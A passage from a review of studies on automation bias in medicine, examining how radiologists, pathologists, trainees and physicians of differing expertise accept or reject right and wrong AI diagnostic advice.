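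The measure is also strict, because moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" counts as a loss. When Kim and colleagues counted only ratings of 3 or 4 as a positive reading for an aneurysm, the share of patients whom the residents correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, the residents' doubts led them to recommend 12 more MRI scans for features that needed none.

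The software also helped the residents find real aneurysms. They found 69% without it and all of them with it, or about 11 more detections among the three residents. The neuroradiologists had little to gain because they already found 94%. This trade-off would be worse in practice, where aneurysms are much rarer than in the experiment. If 2% of patients have one, a system with typical accuracy would raise about nine false alarms for every aneurysm it found.

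Radiologists who recognise a false alarm may still order a follow-up scan. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that the legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by AI even if they doubted it. The neuroradiologists did not behave this way in the experiment, but they faced no risk of being sued there.

### Grading a case and deciding what to do

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 radiology residents for both a BI-RADS grade and a recommendation in each of 15 invented breast cases. The residents read reports that GPT-4 Turbo had drafted and two breast radiologists had checked, but saw no images. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half of the residents saw a correct estimate and half saw one that was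 wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. They recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when given correct estimates and 45.3% when given wrong ones. For patients with cancer, their correct recommendations fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. The other ten residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Across all cases, they recommended the correct next step 90.7% of the time with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones, a difference of one answer in 75.

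As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, but this hardly matters for the advanced residents. If right estimates did not make them worse and wrong ones did not make them better, their unaided accuracy must lie between their accuracy with wrong estimates and their accuracy with right ones, so wrong estimates reduced it very little. They also seem to have recognised the errors. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the early-stage residents' median only fell from 4 to 3.

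Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also report that residents often graded a case correctly but then chose a next step that fitted the wrong estimate. They found this in 19.4% of correctly graded cases, compared with 4.3% for a wrong grade with the right next step. They conclude that trainees stay independent when classifying findings but not when deciding what to do.

Their totals contradict this. Under wrong estimates, the residents chose the right next step in 101 of 150 answers and the right grade in 93, so answers with the right next step and a wrong grade outnumbered those with a wrong next step and the right grade by eight. The experiment also could not detect anyone changing a decision, because each resident answered each case once. Wrong estimates did lower the accuracy of recommendations more than that of grades (16.7 points against 10.7), but the difference could be due to chance.

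The advanced residents' steadiness is surprising because mammography radiologists with more than 15 years of experience followed about half of the wrong suggestions. Years of practice can't explain the difference, since the residents had far fewer. More likely, the residents did better because the written reports already described the findings, so anyone who knew the rules could check the estimate against them. On a mammogram, the reader first has to see the finding and judge its shape. The residents' grades also counted as correct if they fell in the right broad group (1–2, 3 or 4–5), and the wrong estimates were far off. Expertise may protect people best when the evidence against the AI is plain to anyone who can interpret it.

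### Radiologists compared with other physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) separated experts from non-experts by specialty rather than years of training. It compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight cases with the help of advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The supposed source made no significant difference to how well they did.

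Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38 points more accurate. These similar gaps mean that both groups agreed with the advice about equally readily, not that expertise made no difference. Participants either agreed with the suggested diagnosis or rejected it, and the researchers counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct. The gap would therefore be 100 points for someone who agreed with every suggestion and minus 100 for someone who rejected every one.

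Gaube and colleagues report how many physicians rejected both, one or neither of the wrong diagnoses. Those shares and the gaps imply that radiologists accepted about 90% of right diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones, while the other physicians accepted about 75% and 62%. Radiologists were therefore much better at telling right advice from wrong, with a difference of 41 points against 13, but they still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses.

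Even these figures may overstate both groups' accuracy, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis and proposed another wrong one was still scored as correct. The other physicians probably did this more often than the radiologists, so the radiologists' real advantage was probably larger. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so it is unknown how much the wrong advice lowered each group's accuracy.

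The radiologists often had some sense that the wrong advice was poor. On a seven-point quality scale, they rated it about one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice labelled as AI lower than the same advice labelled as human, but they were no better at resisting it. Experts' stated trust in AI is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will follow it.

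Two cases are too few to show which radiologists are easily misled and which are not. Of the radiologists, 27.5% fell for both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% for neither. About a quarter would be in each group if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis. None of the traits that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of practice, predicted who was susceptible.

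The case seems to have mattered more. Wrong advice made an especially large difference on two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to overlook things. Readers who do not know to check those places have no findings of their own to compare with the advice.

### When the AI misses something

Most of the wrong suggestions described so far gave the reader something specific to examine, such as a marked vessel or a named diagnosis. When an AI system fails to mark a cancer, the reader has to find it without a prompt. Kim and colleagues did not test such misses, but many of their readers assumed that commercial software was tuned to catch nearly everything and showed little concern about what it might miss.

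Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with commercial software while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers did not invent the software's errors, but they chose many mammograms that it had misjudged, including 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

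On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. They lost 32 percentage points, or roughly 45% of the cancers they would have found alone. Their experience let them find many of these cancers unaided, but it did not stop them from missing many of the same cancers when they used the software.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, describes one healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two did with AI, although the software had marked three areas. Its suspicion scores for those areas were low (35, 35 and 10 out of 100), which may have reassured the readers.

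Both results could also arise if readers simply called back fewer women in the second round. They would then miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, whatever the software had marked. Everyone read without AI first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the software from that of a second reading. The eye tracking gives some evidence that the software was the cause, though the differences were small. Readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second when the software had missed a cancer (0.44 against 0.47), and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as finding such changes only where the AI was wrong.

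Hall also describes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who saw experienced readers using good judgement on the false alarms and falling into automation bias on the misses. Her point about automation bias is fair, but crediting the readers with good judgement is generous, since they still called back about 61% of the healthy women in the false-alarm cases. All ten readers were experienced, so the study cannot show whether beginners would have missed even more.

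The advanced residents who worked from written reports were not misled in this way. For patients with cancer, they recommended the right next step in 22 of 25 answers when the AI's estimate was right and 24 of 25 when it was falsely reassuring. But the report already described the suspicious finding, whereas an image reader who has stopped looking for a finding cannot use their knowledge of what it means.

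Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, asked three readers to correct draft reports on chest CT scans. GPT-4 had written the drafts, and half of them contained one to three deliberate errors, including both omissions and false findings. The finished reports averaged 0.27 significant errors, compared with 0.38 for reports the readers built from a standard template, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

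This is weak evidence that readers catch abnormalities deliberately left out of a draft. There were only about 15 faulty drafts, and Acosta and colleagues do not separate omissions from false findings, or the certified radiologist's work from that of the two residents. The template also described a normal scan, so a reader who overlooked an abnormality would have left the same false description in the report with or without the AI draft.

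### Objections to the experiments

Sánchez accepts that the mammography experiment shows wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but doesn't accept that it measures the size of the problem in routine screening. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. These objections are reasonable, but not all of them suggest that the experiments exaggerate the problem.

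If a system were nearly always right, readers might accept an even larger share of its errors, since they would have less reason to check it. In the editorial that Hall describes, Clauser makes the related point that experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

The lack of clinical stakes could also have made readers either less or more careful than usual. Gaube and colleagues ran their experiment online, told participants that it would take 10 to 15 minutes and offered them entry to a raffle, which gave them little incentive to study each X-ray closely. Kim and colleagues, however, suspect that their readers were more thorough than usual because they were told to look for aneurysms and were working without a normal day's workload.

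The small number of readers is a more serious problem for the question of expertise, because the most experienced group is usually the smallest. That group had five readers in the mammography experiment and three in the aneurysm study. Still, other small studies also find that less experienced readers are more easily misled. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without AI. They showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made the AI wrong, and the least experienced were the most susceptible. Explanations of the AI's output roughly halved that rate.

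Studies differ much more on the size of the effect than on its direction. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, once alone and once with AI. Wrong advice overturned a previously right judgement at a rate of only 7%. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, but that alone does not show that they were better at spotting its errors, since the AI improved performance overall and relying on it was often the right choice.

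The main argument for planting errors is that it isolates the effect of the advice. In the chest X-ray experiment and the residents' simulation, some participants got right advice on a case and others got wrong advice on the same case, so the difference in their answers can't be due to the wrong-advice cases being harder. With natural errors, researchers have to collect unaided readings to rule out this explanation, as Kim and Taib and their colleagues did.

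But planting wrong suggestions isolates the effect of getting wrong advice instead of right advice. To measure how much wrong advice harms readers at each level of expertise, Dratsch, Gaube, Dusunceli Atman and their colleagues would have needed a group that got no advice.

Planted errors can also fall on easier cases than an AI's own mistakes do. In the British study, readers misjudged 79% of the healthy women in the false-alarm cases before they saw any AI output, so the AI could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. A large set of chest X-ray readings made with a real system better shows how well experts handle an AI's own mistakes.

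## Image readers using real AI systems that sometimes err

Researchers can't choose which cases a real AI system gets wrong, and the difficulty of those cases for experts strongly affects how much accuracy they can lose by following the AI. In a 2026 trial with lung tissue, pathologists working alone were right in only 28% of the readings where the AI was wrong, compared with 83% of all readings. But in a study of bone X-rays, people working alone did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right.

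Good systems are also right most of the time, so studies of them include many cases where correct advice contradicted an expert, and researchers can count how often the expert rejected it. Many image-reading systems give a probability instead of a verdict, so their errors vary in size. If a patient is healthy, estimating a 95% probability of disease is a much worse error than estimating 60%.

### How radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own

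The most detailed evidence comes from Collab-CXR, a public dataset from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). To produce it, the researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without predictions from an AI system, CheXpert. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of a list of findings. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. In some readings they also saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not use. Before they began, they saw 50 example cases with the AI's output and a summary of its accuracy.

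Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the correct answers came from five chest specialists with at least ten years of experience. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. An AI error in this dataset is therefore a disagreement with the panel, which may have been wrong in some cases.

By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to CheXpert's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Radiologists did better when CheXpert put the probability of a finding close to zero and worse when it gave an intermediate probability, and these effects cancelled out.

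Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because very low estimates tend to rise on a second reading with or without AI.

To explain the results, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The evidence from the AI depends on how much more often its output occurs in patients who have the finding than in patients who don't. The model that fitted best was approximately:

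log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

Combining two independent pieces of evidence correctly means giving each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist working alone puts the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI's output is four times as common in patients who have the finding as in those who don't. The correct answer would be 50%, but a radiologist who used the estimated weights would answer about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

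The AI sometimes made radiologists worse because they treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect cannot explain this harm, since someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. If a faint shadow has raised both the radiologist's estimate and the AI's, adding the two counts the shadow twice. For a radiologist who has seen the shadow and expected a higher figure from the AI, an AI estimate of 30% may be a reason to lower their own. When CheXpert's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own, whereas the best use of both sources would usually have lowered it.

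A person can know radiology without knowing how much an AI's evidence overlaps with their own. An expert can therefore read the image well, give the AI too little weight and still reach a worse answer because of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered this behavioral model, but it reproduced the pattern of gains and losses better than the alternatives they tested.

### Whether experience or skill predicted who gained

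About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for predictors of who improved, using data from 140 of these radiologists. They measured the distance between each radiologist's probability and the panel's on a scale of 0 to 100, and defined the gain as the reduction in that distance with AI. Averaged over 15 findings, the effect on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4.

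Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted the gain. Yu and colleagues then used all three traits to divide the radiologists into a group expected to gain less, which gained 0.09 points, and a group expected to gain more, which gained 0.07.

Unaided performance was no better at predicting the gain from AI when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the gain on another. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain about 0.36 points more for each extra point of unaided error. That relationship was an artefact of regression to the mean, and other studies that report larger benefits for weaker readers may have the same flaw.

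Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it. A 2026 review of fracture studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, likewise found that junior clinicians performed worse than senior ones when both used AI, after adjusting for the type of scan.

The size of the AI's error mattered far more to the accuracy of radiologists' estimates than any radiologist characteristic Yu and colleagues had data on. When CheXpert's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' estimates improved by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their estimates worsened by 16.8 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

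Predictions that were too high did most of the damage. When CheXpert's estimate was 20 to 60 points too low, radiologists' estimates improved by two or three points. In the British mammography study, by contrast, experienced readers missed many more cancers when the software had missed them. One possible reason is that the chest radiologists tended to overstate the chance of disease, so a low estimate moved their estimates closer to the panel's. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from these figures, because the AI's error is related to how likely the disease was.

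None of this tests whether experienced radiologists are better at resisting large errors. Yu and colleagues compared radiologists by their overall gain, and large errors were too rare to affect it much. The group with the largest errors had 371 readings, and the group with the smallest had 176,130. If experienced radiologists had lost ten points less than others on those 371 readings, their average gain would have been at most 0.02 points higher. The margin of error on each group's average was about 0.3 points. The result is good evidence that a hospital can't use seniority to tell who will benefit from such a system, but weak evidence about who catches its worst mistakes.

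### Accuracy and calibration together

In November 2026, Martin reanalyzed the dataset in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using all 227 radiologists and a simpler measure of success. A radiologist counted as right about a finding if their probability fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Both figures are high, probably because most of the 15 findings are absent from most X-rays.

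Martin examined two traits, ability and calibration. Ability is a radiologist's unaided accuracy. Calibration is better the closer the radiologist's average confidence is to that accuracy. Confidence is the probability given to the chosen answer, so a radiologist who puts a finding at 20% is 80% confident that it is absent. Someone who is right 90% of the time is equally well calibrated with an average confidence of 94% or 86%, since both are four points off. To limit regression to the mean, Martin measured both traits on patients other than the one whose result was being compared.

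The idea came from an earlier paper that Martin co-authored, *The ABCs of who benefits from working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Those with lower ability gained more from AI, and among people of equal ability, the better calibrated gained more.

Martin found the same pattern among the radiologists, but only when he analysed both traits together. The table gives the change in the gain from AI, in percentage points, for a radiologist who is one standard deviation higher on each trait:

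| Analysis | Higher unaided accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.009 |
| Both together | −0.685 | +0.493 |

Accuracy and calibration are each more weakly associated with the gain when examined separately, because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two traits. Greater accuracy is associated with a smaller gain and better calibration with a larger one, so the two associations partly offset each other. A radiologist one standard deviation above average on both would gain only about 0.2 points less than an average radiologist. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues found that unaided performance alone predicted so little.

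The calibration result is fairly fragile. Both associations kept the same direction in Martin's checks, but neither was statistically significant among 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample. When radiologists had the clinical history, as they normally do in practice, the association with calibration fell to 0.263 and could have been due to chance. It could also have been due to chance when Martin compared radiologists' probabilities with the actual frequency of findings in ten separate bands. This test is stricter because someone who is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others can have an average gap of zero. Martin did not preregister the analysis.

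These associations are also with overall gain, not with catching errors. A less accurate radiologist has more wrong answers for the AI to correct, and could gain more overall while also adopting more of its mistakes. Martin did not separate the readings where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so his results do not show that well-calibrated radiologists resisted wrong advice, though good calibration ought to help them do so.

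### Correct diagnoses lost to real errors

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did make that separation in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from tissue images twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI's prediction and once without. Half had the AI in the first round and half in the second. The tasks included deciding whether a tumour was malignant and where a cancer had started. The AI was right on 97.7% of cases.

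The published counts make it possible to compare each pathologist's diagnosis of a case with and without the AI:

| Pathologist's diagnosis | AI right (5,144 readings) | AI wrong (120 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone and right with AI | 4,327 | 22 |
| Right alone, wrong with AI | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong alone, right with AI | 473 | 4 |
| Wrong alone and wrong with AI | 324 | 82 |

When the AI was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its prediction in 93 of 120 readings, or 77.5%. This rate overstates the harm from relying on the AI, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without it. The pathologists had been right without the AI in 34 readings. With it, they abandoned 12 of those right diagnoses, about 35%, and corrected four wrong ones. The net harm was a drop in accuracy on these cases from 28.3% to 21.7%, or 6.7 percentage points.

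The harm was small because few of the pathologists' diagnoses in these cases were right without the AI. The 120 readings came from 15 cases, each read by eight people, and 13 of those cases were in the third that the pathologists found hardest by themselves. The AI may not have caused all 12 changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, since people do not always give the same answer twice. In the easiest third of cases, nine right diagnoses became wrong even though the AI was right each time.

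Four of the pathologists had more than five years' experience in the subspecialty and four had less. With AI, the senior group's overall accuracy rose from 90.8% to 95.2% and the junior group's from 75.6% to 88.1%. Guo and colleagues do not say how many of the 12 lost diagnoses belonged to each group. With only 15 cases, even a lopsided split would be weak evidence that experience protected the pathologists.

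Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did compare people by experience, but used a much weaker AI. They asked 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, and 54 students to look for abnormalities in arms and hands. The AI had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, little better than chance. Each participant judged three examinations, first without help, then with a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence.

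| Participants | AI right: accuracy before | AI right: accuracy after | AI wrong: accuracy before | AI wrong: accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, the radiographers lost 4.3 points and the students lost 9.6. Although the radiographers had more right answers to lose, they lost fewer, so they must have been harder to sway. They still benefited from good advice, gaining slightly more than the students when the AI was right. Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's verdict (32.7% of the time, against 19.3% for radiographers).

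This pattern is what one would expect if expertise protects people, but the evidence is thin. The figures after the AI's wrong verdicts come from 39 answers by radiographers and 53 by students. The percentages are averages across examinations, and counting every answer equally shrinks the students' loss to about six points while leaving the radiographers' at about four. The "before" figures cover answers about single images and the "after" figures cover whole examinations, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Rainey and colleagues also ran the study online in 2021, and 40 of the 94 participants took it on a mobile phone, which may partly explain why even the qualified radiographers did so poorly without AI.

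This AI also erred on a very different kind of case than the lung trial's AI did, since both groups had been more accurate on the examinations it got wrong than on the ones it got right. A poor system may be more likely than a very good one to fail on cases that people find fairly easy.

An expert's confidence in a particular finding may also matter. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them all first without AI, then at least six weeks later with commercial AI software. With the software, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed.

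In their individual readings, before they discussed the cases with each other, the radiologists withdrew their suspicion of 57 cancers after seeing the AI's output. They had graded 54 of these as 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Overall, they withdrew 39% of the suspicions they had graded 3, but only 7 of the 156 they had graded 4 or 5. A well-calibrated reader should give up weak suspicions more readily than strong ones, and about two-thirds of the grade 3 suspicions they withdrew were false alarms. However, they also dismissed real cancers with subtle signs.

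As in the British study, everyone read without AI first, and the radiologists cleared many more healthy women the second time (86% against 67%), so they may simply have become more reluctant to call women back. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which radiologist had the most experience, so we can't tell from it whether experience made a difference.

An older analysis suggests that software can harm skilled readers more than weaker ones. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-examined mammogram readings made with an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas. The marks appear to have helped weaker readers slightly with easier cancers, while the strongest readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. This is consistent with the strongest readers having more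 correct detections to lose, since they found more of the difficult cancers without it. However, the strongest group was small, and software of that period was much less accurate than current systems.

### Correct advice that experts refuse

In the lung trial, pathologists made far more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. They gave 438 wrong diagnoses while using the AI, and its prediction was right in 344 of those readings. In 797 readings, the AI was right about a case that the same pathologist had got wrong alone. The pathologist still gave a wrong diagnosis in 324 (41%) of them.

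The best of the eight pathologists was right on 96.5% of cases with the AI, while the AI alone was right on 97.7%. Even the most senior pathologists would have done better in this trial by copying every prediction. Doing this elsewhere would be risky, because the trial took place at a single hospital. In other tests, the AI was worse at distinguishing benign from malignant biopsies when they came from a second hospital than when they came from the one where it was developed.

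The AI was wrong on 15 cases, so each group of four pathologists saw 60 wrong predictions. The junior group gave 312 wrong diagnoses with AI, so at least 252 of them came when the AI was right. The senior group gave at most 92 such diagnoses. The junior pathologists therefore missed more chances to be corrected, but they also had many more errors to correct (642 when working alone, against 241 for the senior group). These totals are not enough to determine which group was more likely to reject a correction it needed.

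Other research suggests that experts resist advice more than non-experts do. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite work on professional forecasters, who relied on algorithms less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

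Readers may sometimes refuse the AI's advice because weighing it takes effort. In a field study that Wolczynski and colleagues describe, radiologists in two of three hospital departments found this so demanding that they stopped using the AI's output in their final judgements.

However, less experienced people also give AI too little weight. The radiologists in Collab-CXR varied widely in skill, and as a group they gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in a separate experiment, where participants kept their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate than people.

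In the lung trial, a general reluctance to follow the AI would have led to more wrong diagnoses. If the eight pathologists had ignored it completely, they would have avoided at most 32 lost diagnoses, only 12 of which involved a wrong prediction, but missed 477 corrections.

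## Doctors given wrong written diagnoses and advice

Most of the image readers described so far received a grade, a probability or a marked area, which they could compare with the image. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient receives a written argument, which may name a diagnosis, list the findings that support it and recommend tests. The argument gives the doctor more to check, but it also draws attention to the facts that fit the suggested diagnosis and away from those that don't. Doctors can also choose whether to consult the chatbot, so some will avoid a wrong answer by not asking.

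Some clinicians worry that confident prose makes errors harder to catch. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 22 professionals, 17 of whom raised the concern that AI can be wrong while sounding certain. A consultant surgeon said that people can usually tell when a junior doctor is mistaken, for instance because the doctor sounds uncertain, but that when a confident AI is wrong, "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". Sánchez shares this concern but notes that none of the reviewed studies tested it directly. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with and without the reasoning behind it.

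### Physicians given ChatGPT's suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had medical degrees and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could use the usual medical references and could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

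Half of the physicians got unaltered, error-free recommendations from ChatGPT. The other half got recommendations with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six cases. The planted errors were written in the style of a real chatbot.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. Physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each, choosing the best leading diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

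| Group | Diagnostic reasoning score | Leading diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free suggestions | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Suggestions wrong on three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Adjusted difference | 14.0 points | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because they cover all six cases, and only three had errors. If the errors lowered accuracy only on those three, the physicians named the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of them, 29 points below the other group's average. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy on the faulty cases fell by around 40 points, to about 50%.

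As in several of the radiology experiments, nobody worked without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of correct suggestions. That benefit may have been small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 trial in which 50 American-style generalists and emergency physicians diagnosed similar written cases. The median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without one, even though the model alone outscored the unaided group by 16 points. If good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan that little, nearly all of the gap came from the harm done by wrong advice. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they have had training in AI, as everyone in Qazi and colleagues' trial had.

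The trial is too small to compare senior and junior physicians. The entry criteria listed in *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* admitted both provisionally and fully registered doctors, so participants could have ranged from recent graduates to veterans. But splitting each group in half by years of practice would leave 11 physicians in each of the four subgroups. Judging by the spread of the scores, the margin of error on the difference between senior and junior physicians' score losses would be at least 12 points either way, nearly as large as the whole effect.

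### Biased predictions for patients with respiratory failure

A much larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by Jabbour and colleagues, did collect answers without AI. It tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with an AI model's ratings of the three diagnoses, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

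Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Real systems can learn similar biases from their training data. For example, a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women could learn to rate women as low-risk.

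About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each rating, in the form of a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were right 73% of the time, and the ratings changed that figure as follows:

| AI model | Change in accuracy, rating only | Change in accuracy, rating and heatmap |
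|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased ratings alone therefore eliminated at least 15% of the right answers the clinicians would otherwise have given. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. The heatmaps recovered only about two percentage points of accuracy, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that they did little to help clinicians recognize a biased model.

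That result counts against the idea that experts catch an AI's errors whenever the evidence against it is plain. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was using the wrong part of the image. But the evidence may have been plain only to someone used to reading X-rays. Any doctor knows that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but it takes some skill with images to see that a coloured patch lies over bone and to work out what that implies about the model. The Hospitalist acknowledges that other kinds of clinician might have understood the explanations better.

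These figures combine physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so they can't show whether the physicians' longer training protected them. The participants were also younger than average for their professions, and they answered a web survey instead of treating patients.

### Cardiologists and other doctors reading heart traces

Years of practice, a specialty that matches the case and training in AI could each make a doctor better at catching errors, and a doctor can have one without the others. The best evidence on specialty comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Nearly all ECG machines offer a computer-generated diagnosis, and doctors were dealing with wrong ones long before chatbots. These written diagnoses are short and come without an explanation.

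Southern and Arnsten (2009) measured how such errors affect treatment in an early trial, *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making*. They gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a brief case and an ECG, then asked them to interpret the ECG and choose a treatment. The residents drew their handouts from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and others had no computer reading.

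The wrong reading changed what the residents wanted to do, but not how they interpreted the ECG. Of those who saw it, 30% chose revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies that measure only interpretations will underestimate the effect of computer errors. The trial used a single ECG, but it had an unaided comparison group, so it is better evidence than the simulation with breast reports that wrong advice can change trainees' decisions without changing their interpretations.

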